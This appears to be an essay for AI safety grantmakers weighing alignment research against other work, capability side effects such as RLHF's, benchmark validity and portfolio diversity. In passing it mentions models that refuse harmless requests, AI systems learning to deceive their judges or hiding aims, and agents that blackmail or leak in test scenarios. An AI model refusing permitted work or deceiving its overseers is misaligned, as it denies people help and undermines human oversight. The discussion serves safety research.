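But some problems may arise before AI can solve them. AI systems could become very good at manipulating people before they become good at devising defences against it. Other problems take time to solve, however intelligent the AI is. Even with excellent advice, the world's governments might be unable to agree on new institutions within a month. People who expect a fair settlement may also be less inclined to race for power, so a credible plan could help years before anyone carries it out. And if alignment fails, there will be no aligned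 AI to solve the remaining problems. The premise that aligned AI will solve them is plausible for problems that mainly require hard thinking, but less so for problems that require many people to agree.

The third premise is true, but it applies to narrow tests as well. The image classifier work was labelled "alignment", and Soares still thought it missed the point. He complains that people water down the term by applying it to whatever they already study. If money depended on the label, more people would have a reason to do this. A funder can keep out useless work, on alignment or on export controls, by asking each applicant for a specific theory of change and checking its weakest step.

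### Critch's scores

In his survey, Critch instead gave ten research areas separate scores out of 10 for how much they help with existential safety, how much a researcher learns from working in them, and how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. He defines existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity at least as serious as extinction. He calls the scores entirely subjective. The table shows seven of the ten areas.

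| Area | What researchers study | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | How AI can learn what people want | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | How AI can cope with situations unlike its training | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | The basic theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
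| Fairness | How to make automated decisions fair | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | How algorithms can combine many people's wishes into a decision | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | How to make a model's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | How to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Critch gives preference learning his joint-lowest score for helpfulness, although it is close to the core of alignment. He argues that companies will do this work anyway because they want products that customers like. He adds that progress in alignment generally brings powerful systems into use sooner, which leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them. In his view, relevance to alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for research to be helpful.

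The high scores go to areas that could help governments. Critch expects the public to demand that AI have certain properties, such as being fair or not causing extinction. Legislators seldom require what looks technically impossible. Companies can say that nobody could comply if a method for meeting a demand is ten years away, but that excuse is much weaker if researchers have already published one. Critch considers developing such methods in advance the most important thing a computer scientist can do for existential safety.

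A reader who had worked for a medical equipment company doubted that missing technology was the obstacle to regulating AI companies. Makers of diagnostic equipment that contains AI already have to document each step of development, and regulators can inspect the records and keep a product off the market. The reader argued that governments could impose the same duties on AI companies without any new research. This objection is convincing for record-keeping and inspections, but less so for a rule that a model must have no hidden aims, because an inspector would need some way to check for them.

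A single score for helpfulness can also hide large differences between projects. Agent foundations gets only 3, which Critch explains by saying that well-aimed work could help a great deal, while other work could make harmful systems more powerful. A funder who took the 3 to mean that the work makes little difference might reject the whole area, when it would do better to choose projects within it carefully.

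Critch values the area for what it teaches about scale. If people carry out an AI operation a million times, and one failure could be catastrophic, being just 55% sure that all of them are safe requires being about 99.99994% sure of each. A method that aligns one system with one user almost every time could fall far short of that.

### Christiano's reply

In the comments on Critch's survey, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, questioned the low scores. His case for alignment research is that AI systems may try to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. This is less likely to happen if developers can better control what their systems try to do. Christiano couldn't tell which step of this argument Critch rejected.

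Much of the disagreement was about how companies decide when to release a product. Suppose a company releases a system once its reliability reaches 7 out of 10. Research on reliability then brings the release forward, but the released system still scores 7. Now suppose the company releases a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 12. If research makes reliability easier to achieve, the company may release a system that scores 8 for reliability and 4 for speed instead of 7 and 5, so the public gets a safer product. Christiano found the second case more plausible. Critch confirmed that his view was close to the first, because he thinks release decisions depend mostly on reliability. Past releases could provide evidence on this, and a funder who wants to use Critch's scores should look for it.

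Another weakness in Critch's argument is that companies have good reason to fix only the failures their customers notice. A model that behaves well in ordinary use but badly in rare, high-stakes situations could still sell well. One commenter similarly argued that AI products could pass a company's internal review, cause no immediate lawsuits and still be dangerously misaligned. Critch's score of 1 seems reasonable for research that makes chatbots more pleasant, but too low for research on the worst cases that Ngo has in mind.

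Christiano also thinks work other than alignment matters. He told Critch that improving the institutions that will have to deal with AI was one of the most important things anyone could do, though he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it. He also gave high priority to making AI better at tasks that help guide society. Critch and Christiano disagree about the value of alignment research, but both would reject relevance to alignment as the only test.

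### Problems that alignment would leave

Critch later extended his argument to all technical safety work. People can misuse any advance, including one in alignment. An obedient AI system will help a reckless developer write code, and a truthful one will answer that developer's questions. Interpretability helps developers understand what they are building, so they may build it faster. Whether an idea makes the world safer therefore depends on who receives it and what they do with it, so a researcher needs a model of society as well as the technology.

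The interpretability group is counting on developers to use its method in release decisions. If developers used it only to fix faults that annoy customers, the method would be just as relevant to alignment but much less useful for safety. The foundation could ask which companies have shown interest and what they would do with a bad result. Critch admits he has no simple rule for answering such questions. The questions are also easier to answer for applied work than for basic research, so a funder who insisted on good answers would tend to neglect basic research.

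Adam Jones, then at BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, described three problems that would remain even if researchers solved alignment. The first is coordination. A company might skip a safety method it already had because being first with advanced AI would bring such large advantages, and a company that took its time could lose to a less careful rival. A commenter replied that any company with a working method would use it, because a misaligned system would kill its makers too. That is true of a company convinced of the danger, but one that put the danger at 1% and expected the method to delay it by six months might well take the risk.

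Jones's second problem is that the people who control the first very capable systems could gain lasting military, economic and political dominance, and alignment would make the systems more useful to them. The third is that if AI produces all wealth, most people lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed at work. The usual answer is a universal basic income, but Jones asks why a government would keep paying people who offered it nothing in return, and who would pay in countries without AI companies.

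Whether problems of power and economics are separate from alignment again depends on the definition. In the discussion, Jones agreed that AI aligned with the interests of humanity as a whole would probably deal with them too. He preferred the narrower meaning because dividing the challenge into parts makes it easier to work on. Under that meaning, the outcome depends on what the owners of aligned AI want. About 3% of American household spending in 2019 went to gifts and charity, which is a modest hint of how generous those owners would be. Far wealthier people might give more, but a funder who plans to leave the remaining problems to aligned AI is relying on their generosity.

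### Four hard cases

A broader test would measure how much an extra dollar lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by any route, minus any harm it does. This test and the narrow one give the same result for most alignment research, so the choice between them matters mainly for other work.

Biosecurity work includes protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks. It fails the narrow test because none of it helps with alignment. It can pass the broader one, because AI may make it easier for people to design a dangerous pathogen, and a model that obeys its user could help a terrorist do this. Good masks would also help against a pathogen released by a misaligned AI system. Some biosecurity projects study AI models directly. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a grant to examine how well AI benchmark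 scores track real abilities in a biology laboratory. The results could help a company decide whether a high score is a reason to hold a model back, though they would not measure the model's aims.

Chip verification means finding ways for countries to check how many AI chips other countries have and what they use them for. It also fails the narrow test. Its value depends on whether governments ever want a treaty that limits AI development. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they negotiate one seriously, and a good verification method would raise the chance of success from 20% to 40%. The method then adds two percentage points to the chance of a treaty. Soares, who considers such a treaty very unlikely, would use a figure much lower than 10%. Critch's argument about feasibility supports a higher figure, because governments may be more willing to negotiate once they know they could catch cheats.

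AI welfare research asks whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally and, if so, how people should treat them. It does badly on both tests because most of the harm it tries to prevent would fall on AI systems, not people. Some of it overlaps with alignment, such as a proposal to avoid building systems with strong preferences about the wider world, so that people never have to choose between handing power to such systems and denying them rights without good reason. But alignment alone might not help the systems. If the capacity to suffer made AI more productive, the owners of perfectly aligned AI would have a financial reason to allow it. A funder has to decide whether harm to AI systems counts, and evidence about catastrophic risk can't settle that.

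A strict reading of the narrow test would exclude the person who runs an office for safety researchers, because that person does no research. This is absurd if the office lets researchers get more done. Suppose the office costs $1 million a year and houses researchers whose salaries and computing cost $15 million. If it raises their output by 10%, it adds as much research as $1.5 million would buy, and a funder who values all of that research should pay for the office. But if only half of the research concerns alignment, a funder applying the narrow test would count only $750,000, which is less than the office costs.

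### Funders with broader aims

Several large funders have chosen broader tests. Zaremba writes that the OpenAI Foundation picked the first areas of its resilience programme because they combine large, near-term risks with a chance of immediate impact. In biosecurity it prefers defences that work against any pathogen. In cybersecurity it concentrates on important organisations that can't afford to protect themselves as large companies do. Alignment falls under model safety, one of the four areas, where it competes with independent testing and industry standards, which the foundation also plans to support. The foundation gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024. Observer identified $1 million of that for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research at Berkeley on aligning AI systems more capable than people, together about a quarter of the total.

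The Hewlett Foundation's $100 million, five-year programme (2026) covers the protection of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure; security risks from AI, biotechnology and quantum computing; and rules for governing new technologies. Alignment is not among its priorities. Hewlett wants practical solutions to near-term security problems and stresses evidence. That preference makes results easier to check, but it puts long-range alignment research at a disadvantage.

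The Alignment Project, a funding pool run by the UK AI Security Institute, selects for alignment, but its portfolio covers economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity, according to Business Today. A funder with a narrow purpose can therefore draw on many disciplines, and it need not believe that nothing else matters. For example, if Hewlett is already paying to protect power grids, another foundation whose only adviser is an expert on interpretability may do the most good by funding alignment research alone. The same rule would be a mistake for Coefficient Giving, which supplies so much of the field's money that the work it rejects may find no other funder.

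## Safety work that also speeds up AI or does harm

A test that counts every way a project lowers risk must also subtract the harm the project does. In technical research, the harm people discuss most is the capability side effect, which is progress in AI capabilities that results from safety work. For example, if the university group's interpretability research shows how a model stores facts, a company might use the finding to build models that learn faster. Dangerous systems would then arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

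The usual aim is differential progress, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. By this standard, a project can advance capabilities and still be worth funding if it does enough for safety. Hardly anyone thinks safety researchers should avoid every side effect, but people disagree about how to decide what is enough.

### Ratio or net effect

Suppose project 1 yields 10 units of safety and 5 of capability, while project 2 yields 2 units of safety and 0.1 of capability. One rule ranks projects by the ratio of safety to capability. Under this rule, project 2 ranks higher, with a ratio of 20 compared with 2 for project 1.

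The other rule subtracts the harm from the benefit, so it needs a weight, meaning the amount of safety lost per unit of capability added. At a weight of 1, project 1 ranks higher, with a net effect of 5 against 1.9. At 1.9, project 2 ranks higher, with 1.81 against 0.5. The ranking changes at a weight of about 1.63, and project 1 does more harm than good at any weight above 2.

Paul Christiano has defended judging projects by their net effect, against a researcher who called the ratio of safety to capability the right criterion. He would rather have ten units of safety and one unit of capability than one unit of safety and no capability. The ratio rule favours the second option, because any project that adds no capability has an infinite ratio, however little safety it adds.

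The ratio does matter if a funder can support many small projects that add little to AI capability. If project 2 costs a fifth as much as project 1, five projects like it would yield 10 units of safety and only 0.5 of capability for the same money. That is better than project 1 if capability gains do any harm at all. But there may not be five such projects, and a grantmaker would have to spend time investigating each one. The funder should therefore compare net effects for the same total cost, including staff time.

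A simple model shows what the price depends on. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once capabilities reach a certain level, and the world gains c units of capability a year. A project that adds ΔC units brings the dangerous date forward by ΔC/c years. If everyone else produces s units of safety a year, they lose s × ΔC/c units of work. With ΔS for the safety that the project itself adds,

net effect = ΔS − (s/c) × ΔC

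For each unit of capabilities work, s/c units of safety work are lost, where s and c are the units of safety and capabilities work the world produces per year. If both are 100, the loss is 1 unit. If s is 190 and c is still 100, the loss is 1.9 units, because more safety work would have been done in each lost week.

Nobody can measure these units, but the model helps show where people disagree. Some work, such as negotiating a treaty or developing chip verification, needs calendar time more than researchers, and people who rely on it should place a high value on time. Christiano would place a lower value on it, because he expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous level, and he thinks slower progress now would partly lead to faster progress later.

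### What counts as a capability

Both rules require some agreement on what counts as a capability. Christiano pointed out that false and unreliable answers keep companies from using AI, so research on honesty or robustness makes AI products more valuable. His critic wanted to count only general abilities, such as reasoning and planning, because they matter most to AI development and are measurable.

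The critic defined "truthfulness" as a combination of accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (expressing the right amount of confidence) and honesty (reporting what one believes). He classed accuracy as a capability and the other two as safety goals. A project that promises more truthful models could therefore be mostly capabilities research.

The critic also considered interpretability safe to fund, since he could not name a leading model that had become more accurate because of it. Another participant expected interpretability to inspire better model designs and gave a possible early example. The lack of a clear example so far is some reassurance about the university group, but a field may have larger side effects once it starts to succeed.

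### The Safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, tried to settle such questions with data in *Safetywashing*. They asked whether benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, measure safety or just general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an advance in capabilities as an advance in safety.

The team first collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve capabilities benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put all the results on a common scale and found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. If B is the table of results, with a row for each model, and v is the list of weights, then

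capabilities score of model i = (Bv)ᵢ

This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. The team then checked whether models with higher capabilities scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. The table gives some of the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation. All the benchmarks are scored so that higher means safer.

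| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer, used as a measure of alignment | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
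| GCG | Resisting computer-generated text designed to bypass safeguards | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, and the team called correlations below 0.4 low. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities, so a developer could raise its score on those just by training a bigger model.

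The choice of formula can produce the same effect. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another measure, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of 0.20. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence, and another is right 90% of the time and always claims 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score also includes the term p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. This term is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the second model looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate.

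Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with capabilities, and look for safety properties that don't simply follow general ability. They also asked developers to claim safety progress only when safety improves relative to capabilities. They criticised Google DeepMind for reporting a bias benchmark as a safety result when its correlation with capabilities was 0.77 and its designers had meant it only as a comparison. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, urged researchers to work on problems that larger models won't solve.

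That advice is a form of the neglectedness argument. If ordinary progress will fix a fault within two years, a grant to fix it now brings at most two years of benefit. The study also warned that researchers have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work when they apply for grants.

A funder should not use the correlations to score applicants, though. They are calculated across different models, so they show what a benchmark tends to measure but don't directly show what a particular project would do. A researcher can test that by applying the new method to one model and measuring the model's safety and general ability before and after. A method that raises resistance to attacks from 40% to 70% and leaves exam results unchanged clearly advances safety more than capabilities, even if the attack benchmark correlates with capabilities across models. Ren and colleagues object that researchers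 often drift away from such controlled comparisons, but a funder can make them a condition of the grant.

A poor benchmark doesn't discredit a whole field. QuALITY's high correlation shows it is a poor measure of progress in supervising very capable AI, but people may still need to solve that problem. A low correlation proves little, since a benchmark of random numbers would also have one. The study left out fields without established benchmarks, including trojans and transparency. All its chat models date from 2024 or earlier, and eight of the 26 are from a single family, Qwen 1.5.

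### Later tests of safety benchmarks

The study's main concern has held up on newer models, but the individual correlations are less dependable. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capabilities benchmarks than with others of their own kind. The correlation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models did worse. The overall findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

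One popular bias test tells a model only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Results on this test correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

On refusal benchmarks, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A grantmaker should therefore ask whether a model with a better refusal score has just become more cautious overall. Desai and colleagues also found that using an AI model as the judge made benchmarks resemble each other more than testing the same concept did. They did not remove the effect of general ability from their comparisons, and they warn that weak correlations between safety benchmarks may reflect how varied safety is.

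*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and decides which are unsafe. The usual R-Judge score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16 with that test. A program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on the usual score.

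The team also got a misleading result from a small sample. Across seven models, those that did well on R-Judge's harmless records seemed to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). Across 18 models, the correlation was close to zero (0.02). AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so it can favour less capable models, unlike the benchmarks that reward general ability. Of the 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest by this measure and among the weakest on hard science questions.

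Some safety problems may get worse as models improve. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks and reports early evidence from several that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern for blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behaviour across 21 models. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the sample to 40 models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and identifies serious technical and conceptual shortcomings. A single safety score is therefore weak evidence for or against a grant.

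### Training from human feedback

The most disputed case of safety work advancing AI capabilities is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the original model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 for safety reasons. It later helped turn language models into chatbots that the public wanted to use.

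Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argues that early RLHF research was worth doing. The simplest plausible ways to align AI have people judge what a system does and train it on those judgments. When he started, many researchers thought this impractical. He believed the basic method had to work before anyone could study how it fails, for example when a system learns to deceive its judges. More ambitious proposals use the same parts, including one in which AI systems debate each other to help a person judge a difficult question.

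He thinks the side effect was small. His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He estimates that this work sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the harm was much larger. He considered RLHF the main difference between GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities research. Soon afterwards, UBS bank analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, and Habryka raised his estimate by half.

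Christiano replied that ChatGPT's success had other causes. OpenAI had made it free and easy to use, the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and the public had not noticed how good such models already were. He expected that training on examples of good conversations would have produced a similar reaction. He saw only a modest difference between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained on answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003, which it trained with full RLHF. Other changes between the two models may have affected the comparison.

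Habryka's counterexample was Microsoft's Bing chatbot (Sydney), which behaved aggressively towards users. He relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the alternatives to RLHF didn't produce a product fit to sell. But the chatbot also repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

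Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they used the same units. Habryka estimated total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano found this plausible and guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go to the most ambitious research. He had attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks.

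Neither of them put a number on the safety gained, so we can't tell from their figures whether RLHF did more good than harm. In the simple model above, a four-week acceleration removes four weeks of everyone else's safety work, worth about $77 million at the rate Coefficient Giving plans to spend in 2026. Early RLHF research would have had to contribute at least that much to safety to make up for the loss.

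It may well have, but Christiano himself gives a good reason for doubt. Most of the follow-up methods he had hoped to build on RLHF did not work well on models as small as GPT-3. He had expected some to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Researchers could have waited and spent the intervening years on something else. He also thinks critics would have a better case against safety-minded people who helped train large language models in the first place, because those people meant to advance capabilities.

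### When safety work makes release acceptable

Critch argues that alignment research brings powerful systems into use sooner. If so, a project can do harm even if it doesn't make a model more capable. For example, few people would buy a household robot that occasionally injured children. Once researchers fix that fault, millions of people may buy the robot and be exposed to any faults that nobody has found.

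Suppose a company will release a system only if the risk of catastrophe is below 5%. That limit is too high for the public, which would bear most of the harm while the company kept the profits. The risk is initially 10%, so the company holds the system back. A safety project then cuts the risk to 4%, and the company releases the system. The project has raised the risk the public actually faces from zero to 4%.

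If the company had been willing to release the system at a 10% risk, the same project would have cut the risk by six percentage points. If q is the chance that the company would otherwise have held the system back for good, the risk is (1 − q) × 10% without the project and 4% with it, so the project does harm only if q is above 60%. Few people who know how strongly AI companies compete would put q that high for long. The company would more likely have delayed the release by a few months, in which case the project removes that delay but still makes the release safer.

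The argument is more convincing when a project fixes visible faults and leaves hidden ones. A company may then believe the risk is 1% when it is still 10%. Some critics make this charge against RLHF because it trains models to produce answers that look good to people. Christiano replies that companies would have hidden the same faults with cruder methods, and that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study them. His reply covers faults that researchers already know to look for, but it does little to address a system that behaves well until it is capable enough to do serious damage.

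A grantmaker can ask whether a project would detect hidden faults, as the university group hopes to do, or only remove visible ones.

### If someone else would do it anyway

The usual defence of safety work that also advances AI capabilities is that other researchers would soon make the same advance. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, described this view in 2019 as close to a consensus among safety researchers who worked on ordinary machine learning. In *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* (Krueger, 2019), he wrote that the best argument for ignoring these side effects was that someone else would probably do the work within six months. He had avoided some ambitious capabilities projects himself, and each time he saw others do them soon afterwards.

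Krueger mostly agreed with the argument but worried that people believed it because it let them carry on with their research. He knew of no thorough investigation and suggested that one to four people spend up to two years doing one.

If others would soon have had the same idea anyway, publishing it does less harm, but still some. If an idea is worth four days of AI progress and appears six months early, the world is four days ahead for those six months. After that the lead disappears, except for whatever others built on the idea in the meantime. The same reasoning applies to the benefits. If someone else would have made the safety advance six months later, the project should be credited with only six months of benefit. One of Christiano's readers concluded that RLHF research must have been either neutral, because others would have done it, or harmful, because they wouldn't. Christiano replied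 that doing things sooner matters a great deal, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

He also had reason to expect the early start to do more good than harm. Companies would have developed RLHF once it became profitable, so starting years earlier did little to bring forward its commercial use, while safety researchers could learn from it in the meantime. This argument is a good defence of work on problems that will matter commercially later, but a poor one for work that a company can use the next day.

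Safety researchers may also be too few to make much difference to capabilities. Christiano has estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. A few projects probably account for most of this effect, which suggests that funders should look closely at any project that could change how companies train their largest models, rather than spend time on the side effects of every small grant.

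Some researchers now want to advance certain capabilities on purpose. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny want AI systems to be able to take over safety research before they reach more dangerous milestones, and one way to help is to make them better at philosophy and other questions without clear right answers. This would be differential progress if the skill helped safety research more than it helped AI development in general. Critics doubt that anyone can separate the two effects. Asking models to think step by step once looked like a harmless way to get better answers, and it led towards today's reasoning models. The case for such projects also rests partly on the idea that companies have neglected this kind of reasoning and outsiders can easily improve it, but critics point out that the outsiders may then speed up the companies too. And better reasoning doesn't make an AI system trustworthy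 enough to run safety research.

### When nobody knows whether a project helps

For some grants, evaluators don't know whether the effect will be good or bad, which is called sign uncertainty. The three-factor framework can't score harmful projects because its scores are logarithms, and negative numbers have no logarithm. One proposed remedy is to add a fourth factor for the risk that a project backfires.

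Expected value can include harm, but the rankings can then depend on differences in probability too small for any grantmaker to judge reliably. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 8 units of harm. Its expected value is 6 − 3.2 = 2.8 units, which is higher than that of a project certain to do 2 units of good. If the chance of success is 55% instead, the expected value drops to 1.9 and the certain project ranks higher.

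This uncertainty also weakens the case for accepting many failures. In the earlier example, twenty risky grants each had a 5% chance of doing 50 units of good, so together they did 50 units on average, compared with 16 for the safe set. If each risky grant also has a 5% chance of doing 40 units of harm, the average falls to 10, and the safe set is better.

A harmful project is also more likely to be funded when there are many funders. If five funders assess it independently and each has a 20% chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is a 67% chance that at least one will fund it. Adverse selection is therefore more dangerous when other funders rejected a project because they feared harm than when they expected little benefit.

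A funder need not reject every project that might backfire. Doing nothing has risks too, and a rule against any possible harm would exclude nearly all policy work and much technical research. Investigation is worth more when it is unclear whether a project would help or harm. In the example with a 60% chance of success, a funder who could learn the outcome in advance would fund the project if it was going to help and the safe alternative if it wasn't. That would yield 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 units on average, 4 more than funding the project without investigating. No investigation can predict the outcome with certainty, but even a partial answer could be worth several weeks of a grantmaker's time.

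The answer often depends on details that the funder can influence. If the fellowship sends ten graduates into safety research and two into capabilities research they would not otherwise have done, it does net harm only if each of those two does more than five times as much harm as a safety graduate does good. The foundation could ask where earlier graduates went and fund a smaller group first. It could also ask the interpretability group to agree, before starting work, who will review any finding that might help companies train stronger models and what the group will do if the reviewers advise against publication.

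## The case for funding different approaches at once

A project's value depends partly on what others are funding. If three teams are already building tools to find hidden aims in AI models, a fourth may add little, even if it is the best of them. Many funders therefore want AI safety to pursue several approaches at once. They have several reasons, each of which supports a different kind of diversity.

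| What varies | Example | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Research methods | Studying a model's internal parts, or having AI systems debate in front of a human judge | If one method fails, another may work |
| Assumptions about the danger | AI abilities will grow gradually, or they will jump | Methods that share a false assumption fail together |
| Types of work | Research, drafting laws, lobbying, training newcomers | Each type makes the others more useful |
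| People | Economists and psychologists as well as machine learning researchers | People with different knowledge are less likely to overlook or abandon the same good idea |

A field can have one kind of diversity without the others. Interpretability groups in forty countries would employ very different people, but they would all fail if nobody could make sense of a model's internal parts. Research and lobbying are complements rather than alternative bets, because a law against hidden aims in AI models would need both a working test for them and a majority in the legislature.

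OpenAI, which has given money to the Alignment Project, stressed the importance of working from different assumptions. According to Business Today, it wants outside teams to do research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working on more advanced systems.

### The portfolio argument

A second grant can do more good funding a new approach than adding a team to an existing one, even if the new approach is much less promising. Suppose approach A has a 30% chance of solving a safety problem, and a second team working on A would raise this to 33%. Approach B has only a 10% chance. If A and B succeed or fail independently, funding one team on each gives a 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37% chance of solving the problem, compared with 33% for two teams on A.

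B makes a difference only in the 70% of cases where A fails, so it adds 0.7 times its chance of working in those cases. That chance must be above about 4.3% for B to add more than the three percentage points from a second team on A. The total ranges from 30%, if B works only where A does, to 40%, if B works only where A fails.

Approaches often fail together because they depend on the same assumption. Suppose A and B both need AI abilities to grow gradually, which has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, A has a 60% chance of working and B has 20%. If it doesn't, both fail. Overall, A has a 30% chance of working and B has 10%, but the chance that at least one works is 34%, compared with 37% if they were independent. Approach C has an 8% chance of working however AI develops, and the chance that at least one of A and C works is 35.6%. C is therefore a better addition to A than B is, even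 though C is less likely to work on its own.

A grantmaker considering a second approach should ask how it could succeed if the first fails. The answer will be more useful than an estimate of the second approach's overall chance of success. A small funder doesn't need a balanced portfolio if larger funders are paying for the other approaches.

Critics worry that this argument can be used to justify weak projects, because any applicant can claim a 5% chance of success and nobody can prove that the true figure is 0.1%. At 0.1%, B would add 0.07 percentage points, far less than a second team on A would. An unusual project still needs a plausible account of how it would work.

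### Why researchers may crowd into one method

Researchers can each make a sensible choice and still divide their field's work badly. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) illustrated this with chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees a chemist has better odds with X-rays, so they all use X-rays, and nobody finds the structure.

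Kitcher first assumed that each extra researcher adds less than the last. If n people work on a method, its chance of success is p × (1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly the method responds to effort. With N researchers in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

and the field should divide its staff whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. The table shows the results if A has a 30% chance with unlimited staff, B has 10%, and k is 0.1.

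| Researchers | Best number on A | Best number on B | Chance of success if all work on A | Chance with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 19% | 19% |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 26% | 27% |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 30% | 40% |

In a field of ten people, B, the second-best method, should get no staff. In a field of a hundred, it should get almost half, because A, the best method, already has nearly all the people it can use. AI safety has grown enormously since 2017, so on this model the case for funding second-best methods is much stronger than it was then.

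The gains in the table are somewhat too high because Kitcher assumed, to simplify the algebra, that the two methods never both succeed. He notes that dropping this assumption leads to similar conclusions.

He also considered methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. Suppose a field has 100 people and two methods. If each method can use up to 40 people, the field should staff both fully. If each needs 100 or more, everyone should join the better one. People who complain that diversity spreads experts too thinly are right about methods that need that many people. A grantmaker can ask an applicant how many people the approach needs before it produces anything.

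Kitcher thinks a researcher may believe that one approach is better and still have good reason to work on another. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and it turned out to be right.

Kitcher suggested that less noble motives might help divide the work, since a researcher who wants credit has a reason to choose a method with fewer rivals. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, a forum post, points out that people who want glory may also publish fraudulent results. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a good division also depends on institutions inside and outside science.

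Coefficient Giving supplies so much of the funding for AI safety that it is a little like the "philosopher-monarch" Kitcher imagined directing all research. Unlike that monarch, who never misjudges a theory, grantmakers often have to guess.

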